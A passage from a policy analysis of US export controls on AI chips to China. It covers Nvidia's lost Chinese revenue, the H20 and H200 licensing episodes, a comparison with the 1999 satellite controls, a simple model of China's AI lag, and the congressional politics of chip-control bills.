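| 2024 | BIS revises chip thresholds, October 2023 | 12.3 | 60.9 | 20% |
| 2025 | No new limit on the H20 | 25.0 | 130.5 | 19% |
| 2026 | BIS requires a licence for the H20, April 2025 | 19.7 | 215.9 | 9% |

Nvidia could still sell the H20 in China after the October 2023 tightening, and its Chinese revenue doubled in the following year. The licence requirement of April 2025 had a much larger effect. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the rule and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's data-centre chip sales to China were essentially nil by the quarter that ended in October 2025.

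Total revenue still grew by 65% that year, but it might have grown faster without the controls. In fiscal 2025, Nvidia earned about 24 cents in China for every dollar it earned elsewhere. At the same ratio, its sales of $196 billion elsewhere in fiscal 2026 would have come with about $47 billion from China, roughly $27 billion more than it received. Nvidia's pay rules allowed for a similar loss. According to The Energy Mag, a trade publication, the H20 controls automatically lowered the top revenue target for executives by $30 billion, from $190 billion to $160 billion. Nvidia's revenue for the year exceeded even the original target.

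Nvidia spent 8.6% of its revenue on research that year, according to longform.social, a website that summarised its accounts. At that rate, a loss of $27 billion in sales would correspond to about $2.3 billion of research. But Nvidia probably had the money for that research anyway. It returned $41 billion to shareholders during the year, more than twice its research budget of $18.5 billion, which had grown by 43%. A smaller company with thin profits and a few large Chinese customers would be much more exposed.

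Nvidia has not regained its Chinese market for data-centre processors. Its revenue doubled year on year to $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, but its forecast of $130 billion for the next quarter assumes no revenue from selling these processors to China, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). American rules no longer fully explain the loss, because BIS opened a route for H200 sales in January 2026. Nvidia (2026) told investors in its annual report that the Chinese government had discouraged customers from buying its data-centre products, including versions that complied with US controls. Nvidia might therefore have lost some of this revenue whatever BIS decided, although Beijing's preference for domestic chips may partly be a response to the controls.

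Nvidia also warned investors that, outside China, controls had already encouraged customers to design out some American chips and had led some foreign governments to ask its customers to buy from competitors. It gave no figures, and companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of. Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year, so any resulting loss of sales has been too small to show in the totals.

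### When every chip has another buyer

Nvidia lost the Chinese market when it could sell almost everything it made. In November 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "cloud GPUs are sold out", referring to the processors that data centres rent out (Nvidia, 2025). When demand is that high, Nvidia can sell a chip denied to China to someone else, so denial costs far less than the value of the refused sale.

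If production is the bottleneck and other buyers are waiting, a company that is denied a sale to China loses only the difference between its profit on that sale and its profit on the alternative, which may be close to nothing. If it has spare capacity, it loses the whole profit. If it has already built a product that only Chinese customers want, it can also lose the cost of making it. The H20 write-off was a loss of this last kind, and it happened during the boom. Officials can avoid much of that waste by announcing a control early, before companies have designed products around the old limits.

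During a shortage, selling chips to China also hurts American buyers if chips for both markets need the same factory lines, memory and packaging. BIS addresses this risk by requiring that H200 exports not delay American orders.

The argument from scarcity weakens over time because supply can grow. Nvidia pays other companies to make its chips and commits in advance to buying parts and capacity. Those commitments rose from $50.3 billion to $95.2 billion in one quarter, Fortune (2026) reported, and had reached $390 billion by October 2026. If Nvidia had expected large Chinese orders, it could have reserved even more capacity where its suppliers had room to expand. Over several years, some refused sales are therefore truly lost. Refused sales would also matter more if spending on AI fell, because Nvidia would have spare chips and one fewer large market for them.

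### The satellite controls of 1999

Those who expect lasting damage often cite commercial satellites. The United States had long regulated them as weapons, but in 1996 it moved them to the Commerce Department's dual-use list. Soon afterwards, two American manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, were suspected of helping China find out why rockets carrying their satellites had failed. Officials feared that the advice had also helped China's missile programme. Congress ordered satellites back under the State Department's arms rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and the Commerce Department made the transfer in March 1999.

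The American share of the world satellite market fell from 75% to 45% in under two years, according to a trade association cited in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000). The Space Review found that Chinese operators stopped buying satellites subject to US rules and chose European ones. Breaking Defense reported another trade group's estimate of $21 billion in lost manufacturing revenue between 1999 and 2009. William Reinsch, a trade specialist, told Via Satellite (2011) that the market share was "permanently lost".

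*The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020), a CSIS commentary, cites government evidence of harm to the US space industry. In a 2007 survey led by the Air Force Research Laboratory, companies blamed licensing problems for $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales over four years. That was 17% of the industry's foreign sales but only about 1% of its total revenue. The French company Alcatel Space began advertising satellites free of ITAR-controlled parts in 2002. In a later survey by BIS, 257 respondents (22.5%) said US rules had led foreign organisations to design out American space products or avoid buying them, and about 10% said they had changed their own research spending.

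But American manufacturers regained the lost share. Hoffner found that they held 69% of the market in 2013, more than before the tightening, while satellites were still under the arms rules. Much of the earlier fall coincided with the collapse of the dot-com boom, which bankrupted several American satellite operators. The industry also records revenue in the year of launch, usually at least three years after the order, so the share for 2000 would mostly reflect satellites ordered before the rules changed. By 2013 Alcatel's successor had dropped its ITAR-free line, and the State Department had discovered that the company's most profitable model contained American parts after all. Hoffner acknowledges that the American share might have been higher still without the controls. The surveys are good evidence that companies lost orders, but the market figures don't support the claim that the industry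 lost its lead permanently.

The satellite controls are an imperfect guide to the effects of chip controls. The arms rules applied to satellites covered sales to allies as well as to China, whereas the main chip controls are aimed at China and a limited group of other countries. European companies could already build competitive satellites in 1999, but few companies anywhere could match the best American AI chips in 2022. Demand also differed, collapsing for satellites soon after the rules were tightened but soaring for AI chips after the chip controls began.

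These differences suggest that the chip controls should do less harm, at least at first, but the size of the Chinese market suggests they could do more. China accounts for about 24% of world demand for chips, by ITIF's figures, and rivals that win a market of that size can pay for far more research than Alcatel could from a niche in satellites. An early recovery in Nvidia's revenue doesn't show whether rivals will eventually win that market and fund that research.

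### Weighing the cost against military risk

Supporters of controls can accept most of this evidence and still think the losses are justified. They point out that the losses fall on a small part of the economy. Crosignani and colleagues found 156 affected suppliers over about a dozen years, and the company with the most prominent losses from the chip controls later doubled its revenue. But other companies' success does little to help the workers and smaller suppliers who bear the losses.

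The government can also offset some of the harm. The CHIPS and Science Act provided more than $52 billion for chip manufacturing and research, and Crosignani and colleagues suggest pairing controls with policies that raise domestic demand for the restricted products. Raising demand would replace lost sales more directly than subsidizing a new factory, which takes years to build and may not help a company that designs chips or makes tools. Either approach would shift part of the cost of denial to taxpayers.

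Supporters of export controls mainly argue that a chip's price reflects its value to the Chinese buyer but not the military risk. The seller keeps the profit. If the chip later helps design or guide a weapon, the harm falls on people who had no part in the sale. Economists call this an externality, a standard reason for governments to restrict a trade that benefits both parties. A $27 billion loss for Nvidia could be acceptable if the controls sufficiently reduced the danger of losing a war.

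Some economic models support that reasoning. Crosignani and colleagues cite one by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger in which a dominant country can gain from restrictions that destroy value for its own companies. In another, by Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman, comprehensive restrictions on chips could raise welfare in the country that imposes them. These models show that a costly control can be worthwhile under certain assumptions, but they don't establish whether any particular control is worthwhile.

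Officials have little evidence for that judgement. Crosignani and colleagues found no systematic evidence on how controls balance economic losses against security gains, and Schumacher urged governments to analyse the economic effects of their controls regularly. Critics add that sales keep China dependent on American technology, so refusing them would harm American security as well as business. The military benefit can justify the expense only if the control leaves China with less computing power than it would otherwise have had, even after Chinese companies turn to other suppliers and build their own chips.

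## Does refusing chips slow China more than selling it older ones?

Refusing to sell a chip leaves China with less computing power this year, but it may also push Chinese buyers towards domestic chipmakers, which can then grow faster and supply more in later years. Supporters of denial think the immediate loss matters more than this boost to Chinese chipmakers, while those who would sell China chips a generation or two behind the best expect the boost to outweigh the loss. The US government has tried both policies since April 2025, but the results are hard to interpret because Beijing held back imports when Washington allowed them.

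### The case for refusing

AI developers need computing power to experiment with training methods, train models, and answer users' queries, so a developer with fewer chips has to do less of at least one of these. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that the most capable AI would take millions of chips to build, and that only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting that many.

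On this view, the number of chips matters as well as their age. A developer can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together, though this takes extra electricity and engineering. Chips also work for years after delivery, so each sale adds to a stock that later refusals can't reduce. Officials can later approve a sale they refused, but they can't recall a chip that is already running in a Chinese data centre.

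The H200 is old by American standards. Nvidia began production shipments of Vera Rubin, which is two generations newer, in August 2026, according to its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Supporters of denial, however, compare the H200 with what China can make itself. Chris McGuire, a former US official, estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, that Huawei would produce about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and only about 2% as much in 2027. If that is right, denial has not yet created a serious competitor, and H200s would give China computing power it cannot produce itself.

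### The case for selling older chips

Nvidia founder Jensen Huang argued the opposite for years as the company's chief executive. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a July 2025 television interview that the United States should sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology.

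The argument for selling China older Nvidia chips is that its developers will keep buying them instead of switching to Huawei's. Their code is written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and switching means rewriting and retesting the parts that run closest to the hardware. Engineers who have spent their careers on CUDA would rather avoid that work. Huawei therefore loses orders, along with the fault reports that demanding customers send back. Lost orders also slow improvements in chip production, because factories waste fewer chips as they gain experience with a process.

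Refusing to sell chips to China removes that competition. Huawei gets a large home market where customers must put up with faults in its products until it fixes them, and it can later export the improved versions. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and called the controls a failure. Nvidia would gain from looser controls, and part of the fall came from rules that stopped it selling its better products.

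Some supporters add that dependence gives Washington leverage, because it can threaten to stop supplies. But that threat is hard to use more than once, because a government that has seen its companies lose a supplier overnight will spend heavily to avoid a repeat, even if the supplier returns.

The argument for selling also depends on American chips displacing Chinese ones. If Huawei can already sell everything it makes, an imported H200 takes no customer away from it and adds to China's total supply of chips. For the same reason, a refused sale costs Nvidia little while American buyers are queuing for its chips. The case for selling is therefore weakest when China is short of chips. It is stronger if investors decide whether to build the next factory based on how much competition it will face when it opens.

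### The H20: three months of refusal

The first test involved the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2023 thresholds. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, citing the risk that buyers would use it in a supercomputer, and sales stopped. In July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant licences, and in August the government issued the first ones in return for a share of the revenue.

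Nvidia's Chinese customers did not come back. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia shipped them no H20s in the quarter that ended in July 2025, but that its finance chief, Colette Kress, thought sales could reach $5 billion in the next quarter if "geopolitical issues" receded. By the time of its November filing, Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from H20s under the licences, 1% of that amount, according to a summary by Game Industry Library (2025).

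Beijing was largely responsible. At the end of July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over allegations that the H20 contained security flaws, which Nvidia denied, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. So Washington alone blocked the H20 for only about three months, far too short a time to change what Chinese factories could produce. But once Washington had interrupted the trade, permission to sell was not enough to restore it.

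### The H200 and its conditions

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which has more than six times the H20's total processing performance (TPP). BIS implemented the decision in January 2026 by allowing case-by-case review of exports of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X.

Besides the independent testing and the protection for American orders, the rule contains several conditions that bear on how much computing power China gains. A summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie sets them out:

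- The cap on sales to China, at half of US shipments, applies separately to each product and counts total TPP.
- The exporter must certify that the order will not divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users.
- The exporter must describe the physical security at the site that receives the chips.
- The exporter must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.
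- If the buyer rents out computing power, it may not pass the "weights" of a model trained on the chips, the numbers that make up the finished model, to a user whom the licence does not disclose, unless BIS agrees.

The easier review covers only exports from the United States, and TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to import the chips into the United States and pay a 25% duty before sending them to China.

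These conditions are mainly meant to protect American supply and keep the chips away from military users and other forbidden parties. They do not stop a lawful commercial buyer from using its H200s to train the best model it can. The rule gives some reassurance to people who worry that a Chinese company's chips will end up in a weapons laboratory. Only the cap addresses the overall pace of Chinese AI, and it is generous because it rises with American sales.

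### Sought, approved, shipped and used

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to publish licence records for these chips, using a clause of ECRA that allows disclosure in the national interest. The committee's announcement, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), describes requests to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China. BIS approved 879,868 of them, about 26%, between December 2025 and May 2026.

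| Approved buyer | Chips |
|---|---:|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
| All other buyers | 607,868 |
| **Total** | **879,868** |

The company figures come from Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). All four named companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), and together they account for 31% of the approvals. McGuire called this "astonishing" and doubted that Commerce had done any serious security review. But being on the list does not by itself stop a company from receiving exports, and the Pentagon added some of the buyers only after BIS had approved their licences.

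The same records show that officials approved about one chip in four. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, concluded that they had been selective, but the approval rate is weak evidence of that, because a seller that expects officials to cut its request has good reason to ask for more than it needs. The cap would also have ruled out much of the total requested. To send 3.4 million chips to China, Nvidia and AMD would have needed to ship 6.8 million of the same models to American users. Even the approved quantity requires 1.76 million.

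Approval also does not guarantee shipment. As of 11 May 2026, the records listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped", and EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips...*, notes that the records do not confirm any deliveries. Nvidia first shipped H200s to China in the quarter that ended in July, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026).

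Deliveries were small at first. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by late August, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). The same report gives the American limit as 100,000 H200s per company. Tencent's 150,000 in the House records is consistent with that limit only if the total includes AMD chips or counts subsidiaries separately.

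In November, Reuters reported that around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips stored there count as exports even though no developer can use them. There is no public count of the H200s that Chinese companies have installed and used.

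### Reconciling Nvidia's revenue figures

Four statements about Nvidia's sales to China seem to contradict one another.

- In the quarter to July 2026, H200 sales to China were less than 1% of data-centre revenue.
- Nvidia forecast no revenue from such sales in the following quarter.
- In that following quarter, to 25 October, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China.
- Customers in China and Hong Kong provide about 9.5% of its revenue.

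Less than 1% of the July quarter's $89 billion in data-centre revenue is less than $890 million. Nvidia's forecast of zero left out sales it could not count on, a decision it attributed in the August call to "ongoing geopolitical uncertainty". Actual sales were $2.4 billion, about 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue Nvidia reported for the October quarter.

The 9.5% is too broad to use as an estimate of H200 sales. It comes to about $11 billion if it refers to the same quarter. It covers every kind of product, including chips for gaming and other uses that need no licence. Because Nvidia sorts customers by headquarters, it may also include equipment that server makers based in China or Hong Kong sell on to other countries.

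Licensed sales over the two quarters totaled less than $3.3 billion. At an assumed price of about $25,000 per chip, that is at most about 130,000 chips, or 15% of the number BIS approved for Nvidia and AMD together.

At the same price, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth $15 billion, more than four times what Nvidia reported, so Nvidia cannot have booked most of them as sales to Chinese customers. The chips may still belong to Nvidia or to a distributor, or the 600,000 figure may be too high. Nvidia (2026) lists inventories of $31.6 billion in its July-quarter accounts, but that figure covers all its products, and the company attributed the increase to preparations for Vera Rubin.

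The $2.4 billion figure is also not backed by a formal filing. Nvidia gave it on its November earnings call and then missed the deadline for its quarterly report, according to the newsletter Second Order by TKN (2026). The company is checking whether some shipments of controlled products in Taiwan complied with US rules, so the figures may change.

On that call Kress, then interim chief executive, announced that Nvidia was no longer shipping to China any licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

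### Why Beijing limits imports

The Chinese government is still restricting Chinese companies' access to H200s, even though they want more computing power than they can get. According to AsiaOne, it is doing so because it wants to depend less on American technology. It has reason to be cautious, because in 2025 Washington stopped sales of the H20 without notice after Nvidia had sold the chip legally in China for more than a year. A company that builds its data centres around the H200 could lose its supply in the same way.

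Import limits also guarantee orders for domestic chipmakers. A private company free to choose will usually buy the better chip, even if the country as a whole would gain from a strong domestic supplier. By rationing imports, Beijing makes each company bear part of the cost of developing such a supplier. Beijing can also adjust the ration. Batches of 10,000 chips help the leading developers with their most demanding work while leaving most of the market to Huawei and its domestic competitors.

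This seriously weakens the case for selling. Lutnick's plan depends on Chinese developers buying enough American chips to keep relying on them. If Beijing allows in only the chips that its own companies can't supply, China gets the extra computing power and Huawei keeps its market. Beijing's willingness to leave chips in a warehouse suggests that Chinese officials also see dependence on Nvidia as a danger. That supports one premise of the case for selling, but it also shows that they are acting to prevent that dependence.

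Beijing's import limits also weaken the case for denial while they last, because an American refusal changes nothing if the Chinese government would have blocked the same chip. American approvals still matter because they give Beijing a choice. If the reported stock in Hong Kong is real, Chinese officials could release several hundred thousand H200s whenever they needed computing power more than they wanted to protect Huawei.

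### What China can make for itself

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. The H200 and MI325X sales approved the following winter and spring covered more than four times as many chips, each more powerful than Huawei's best at the time. If all of them had been put to use, they would have added more computing power than several years of Huawei's production at the 2025 rate. Huawei's production has probably grown since then, and BIS had a reason to estimate low, because a low estimate made its controls look effective.

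Memory has been one of the main limits on that production. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data quickly. Three companies, two in South Korea and one in the United States, make nearly all of it, and BIS restricted its sale to China in December 2024. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that the Chinese memory maker CXMT could produce about two million stacks in 2026. That would be enough for around 250,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each.

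A memory shortage strengthens the case for denial in the short run. If Huawei cannot get enough memory, changes in demand from Chinese customers will not affect how many chips it makes this year. Imported H200s come with their memory attached, so their buyers avoid the shortage. Over a longer period, the shortage gives CXMT and its backers a strong reason to expand.

Chinese developers have described the effects themselves. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In its December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that American companies could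 devote large amounts of computing power to research while his team needed most of its own to serve customers. Developers may exaggerate a shortage to excuse a weaker product, but these statements are more credible because they embarrass a government that plays down the controls.

Software has also held back substitution. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems, and returned to Nvidia's for training while using Huawei's to run the model. Huang wants to preserve this kind of dependence. It had survived almost three years of controls, partly because Chinese companies still had large numbers of Nvidia chips.

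The most useful estimate of the overall balance comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025), which compiled a dataset of about 500 large computing clusters. In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of their total performance and China about 15%. The true ratio could be quite different, because the data cover perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity and Chinese companies have become more secretive about what they own. The dataset also counts machines by location, so China's share leaves out those that Chinese developers rent in other countries.

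### How far behind are Chinese models?

China has a fifth of America's computing power, but its measured lag in AI is short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, to calculate how far the best model with downloadable weights trailed the best closed models available to the public. On 3 December 2026 the gap was about three months, and the best downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

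The gap was wider in hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that open-weight models were six to seven months behind. Epoch measured open-weight models in general, but the best of these are Chinese.

Neither figure isolates the effect of chip controls. By Raschka's calculation, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, twice as far behind as Kimi, although Amazon can buy all the chips it can pay for. So some of the variation comes from how much a company invests in open models and how good its researchers are. The comparison also leaves out models that American companies have built but not released, so Kimi is more than three months behind the real frontier.

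The licensed H200s also can't explain much of China's position, because the first arrived between late April and late July 2026, and a developer needs months to install chips, train a model and release it. The Chinese models of late 2026 mostly reflect hardware that companies obtained earlier: chips bought before the 2022 rules, the reduced versions Nvidia sold until October 2023, H20s from before April 2025, domestic chips, and rented or smuggled machines.

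### A simple model of the lag

Simple arithmetic gives an idea of how long the lag ought to be. Suppose that the leader's computing power grows by a factor *g* each year and that the rival always has a fraction *f* of it. The rival's lag, *L*, is the number of years since the leader had as much computing power as the rival has now. Going back *L* years divides the leader's computing power by *g* to the power *L*, so

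1 / g^L = f

and therefore

L = ln(1/f) / ln(g)

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year. If the leader's computing power grows fourfold a year (*g* = 4) and the rival has 20% as much (*f* = 0.2), the ratio in the data from Pilz and colleagues, the lag is 1.16 years, or about 14 months. If the rival has 30% as much, the lag falls to 0.87 years, or just over 10 months. Raising the rival's share by half shortens the lag by only three and a half months, because a fast-growing leader passes through each level of computing power quickly.

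The formula can also be used to estimate how much chip sales would shorten the lag. Suppose that American companies own the equivalent of 12 million H100s and China a fifth as many, roughly in line with Epoch AI's early-2026 estimate of more than 15 million worldwide. Delivering all 879,868 approved chips would raise China's total from 20% to about 27% of the American one and shorten the lag by a little under three months. The most Nvidia could have sold by October, 130,000 chips, would shorten it by about two weeks. If American computing power tripled before all the approved chips arrived, and China kept pace from other sources, the full delivery would shorten the lag by only about one month.

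These results can support either refusing or selling the chips. The three months China gains from the sales are valuable if a single generation of AI could decide a military or economic contest, but they are a small gain if the sales delay Chinese chipmaking by years.

### Why the observed lag is shorter

The formula predicts a lag of about 14 months, while Raschka found three months and Epoch AI six to seven. Under the formula, a three-month lag with *g* = 4 would mean that China had 71% of America's computing power, which is implausibly high.

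Better methods explain a large part of the difference. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is a factor of nearly three a year. A rival that learns the new methods as soon as the leader does can match last year's best model with a third of the computing power that the leader used. If *a* is the yearly gain in efficiency, the formula becomes

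L = ln(1/f) / ln(g × a)

With *a* = 3, a rival with 20% of the leader's computing power is just under 8 months behind, and one with 30% is just under 6. These results are close to Epoch AI's figure for hacking. The table gives the lag in months under this assumption and two simpler ones. The slower-growth column uses a factor of 2.5, the yearly growth in the leading clusters' performance in the data from Pilz and colleagues.

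| Rival's share of leader's computing power | Growth of 2.5 a year | Growth of 4 a year | Growth of 4 a year, with shared efficiency gains of 3 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 30.2 | 19.9 | 11.1 |
| 20% | 21.1 | 13.9 | 7.8 |
| 30% | 15.8 | 10.4 | 5.8 |
| 50% | 9.1 | 6.0 | 3.3 |

Even with shared efficiency gains, a follower would need about half of the leader's computing power to stay only three months behind. Rented and smuggled chips close some of the remaining gap by giving Chinese developers a larger share of computing power than is located in China. Developers can also train on the answers of a rival's model, a technique called distillation, which takes far less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch. And a follower knows which research directions worked, so it can skip many of the leader's failed experiments.

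A country with a fifth of the computing power can also concentrate it, giving one developer enough for an excellent model while others go without. The lag of the best model therefore understates what denial achieves. The shortage will still limit how many users a company can serve, how many agents it can run at once and how many experiments it can run, which is what Lin complained about. If the military and economic value of AI comes from running it on a very large scale, computing power matters more than a three-month lag on a benchmark would suggest.

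Supporters of limited sales can reply that China has still stayed close to the frontier through four years of controls. That is a fair objection to the claim that denial would leave Chinese AI far behind, but it does not show that the controls had no effect. Nobody knows whether Chinese developers would have caught up or moved ahead with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips.

### How fast would China have replaced American chips anyway?

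The two sides disagree most about how China's chip industry would have developed without the controls. China was already trying to make its own chips. Its 2015 industrial plan, *Made in China 2025*, set targets for self-sufficiency in chips, and Huawei announced its first Ascend AI chips in 2018, four years before the October 2022 rules. If this programme would have moved at the same speed anyway, refusing chips deprives China of computing power without helping its chipmakers. If Chinese companies would have kept buying from Nvidia and left Huawei with few customers, the controls are responsible for much of Huawei's growth.

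An example with invented numbers shows how much the answer depends on this. In this example, China's chipmakers produce one unit of computing power in the first year. If chips are denied, their output doubles every year. If limited sales are allowed, China imports two units a year, but competition slows the growth of domestic output to 60% a year. The table shows the total computing power China has acquired.

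| End of year | Denial | Limited sales |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 15.0 | 17.3 |
| 5 | 31.0 | 25.8 |

Denial leaves China with less for the first four years and more from the fifth. If sales slowed domestic growth only slightly, to 90% a year, the crossover would come just after the sixth year. If sales did not slow it at all, perhaps because memory was the real limit or because Beijing protected Huawei's market anyway, denial would leave China with less throughout.

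Part of the disagreement is about time. People who expect AI to transform military power within three or four years should favour denial even if they accept most of what Huang says about Huawei, while those who expect a contest lasting decades should care more about who makes the chips in the 2030s. The evidence so far supports denial over the shorter period, because Chinese chipmakers seem to have been short of memory and manufacturing capacity rather than customers, and Beijing has limited the imports that were supposed to keep buyers using Nvidia's chips. There is much less evidence about the effects over a decade, because the factories that companies planned in response to the controls of 2022 to 2024 take years to build and longer to run well.

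Some of the missing evidence is obtainable. Huawei's order book would show whether it still sells all its chips when Chinese companies can get H200s. Figures for CXMT's output and the share of its memory stacks that work would show how soon the memory bottleneck will ease. It would also help to know which chips the leading Chinese developers use for their largest training runs, since a move to Huawei's would mean they had already done most of the work of leaving CUDA.

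A decision by Beijing to release the H200s in Hong Kong would be the most informative event. If Chinese models then improved faster over the following year while Huawei's sales held up, the sale would have helped China without hurting its chipmakers. If Huawei's customers cancelled orders and its suppliers postponed new factories, that would be the first good evidence for Huang's argument.

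## Why does support in both parties turn into law so slowly?

On 21 January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would ban sales of the best American AI chips to China and let Congress review sales of weaker ones. In March the committee voted 42 to 0 for the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters track where their chips go. Neither bill had become law by the start of December.

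A third bill, the MATCH Act, would press allies to stop selling China the machines that make chips. All three bills finally seemed close to passing on 8 December, when Mike Rogers, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, released a final text of the annual defence bill, the NDAA. The text contained versions of all three, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). As of 9 December, the House had not yet voted on the text, and the Senate and the president still had to approve it.

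The committee votes are a poor guide to whether a bill will become law. They are public, and few members want to be on record as helping China's military. But much of what happens to a bill afterwards involves no recorded vote, and the export control bills stalled at those stages.

### A provision that passed the Senate and disappeared

The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before exporting advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. The Senate approved it in October 2025 as part of its version of the annual defense bill, the NDAA, which passed by 77 votes to 20 (Ripon Advance, *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA*, 2025). House and Senate leaders then negotiated a single text and left the provision out. In *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, Khawam (2026) attributes the omission to lobbying by the White House and Nvidia.

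The GAIN AI Act failed without any senator having to vote against it. Negotiators left it out of the final defence bill, and members could then only accept or reject the whole bill, which was many hundreds of pages long. None of them were going to vote against military pay because of a dispute over chip sales.

In 2018, the Senate voted 85 to 10 for a defence bill that would have restored penalties on ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, after the Trump administration had agreed to lift them. The White House objected, and negotiators removed the provision.

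The idea behind the GAIN AI Act survived in a weaker form. BIS's January 2026 rule on the H200 makes exporters certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. But BIS can drop that condition without Congress, which it could not have done if the Act had become law.

### Concentrated losses and scattered benefits

Nvidia had far more reason to fight the GAIN AI Act than any member of the public had to defend it. The economist Mancur Olson described the general problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a policy helps everyone a little and hurts a few people a lot, usually only those few will organise.

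Nvidia has far more money at stake in chip controls than any individual American. Its lost Chinese revenue in fiscal 2026 came to roughly $27 billion, by the estimate given earlier. If denial produced a security benefit worth the same amount to the American public, each person's share would be about $80, too little to justify hiring a lobbyist. The benefit is also hard to see because it consists largely of attacks and defeats that never happen, while Nvidia can count its lost orders every quarter.

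Official disclosures show only part of the effort that companies put into such fights. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a company reports each quarter what it spent on lobbying and which bills it lobbied on, but not how much it spent on each bill. It also doesn't have to count everything it spends on persuading the public.

That second gap matters here because someone may have paid for a public campaign against the AI OVERWATCH Act. Shortly before the committee vote, about a dozen conservative influencers posted very similar attacks on the bill within a two-day span. Two made the same typo, writing "Al" with a lower-case L instead of "AI". Khawam reports that several of the accounts had ties to Influenceable, a public relations firm that had previously run undisclosed paid campaigns. Brian Mast, the bill's sponsor and the committee's Republican chair, blamed Nvidia. Nvidia has not confirmed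 any connection, and the publication that documented the posts did not identify anyone who paid for them.

The campaign seems to have changed few votes, since the bill passed 42 to 2 a few days later. Nvidia's lobbying against the GAIN AI Act worked much better, probably because it reached a handful of negotiators who did not have to vote in public. The White House also sided with Nvidia, so it is unclear what the company could have achieved alone.

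Olson's argument explains less when other companies stand to gain from denial. American AI developers compete with Chinese ones, so they benefit if their rivals have fewer chips. Mast's bill would have cost Nvidia sales, but it gave some large American cloud companies a reason to support it. Those that met certain security and ownership standards could have sent chips to their own data centres in most countries without a licence, provided they kept more than half of their computing power in the United States.

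### How many people can stop a bill

A popular bill on export controls can fail even with few opponents, because it needs agreement at several stages. It normally goes through House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, then needs floor time in each chamber, and in the Senate it usually needs 60 votes to end debate. If six people or groups must agree, and each is independently 90% likely to do so, the bill has only a 53% chance of getting through. Real decisions are not independent, because a leader who sees broad support is more likely to go along.

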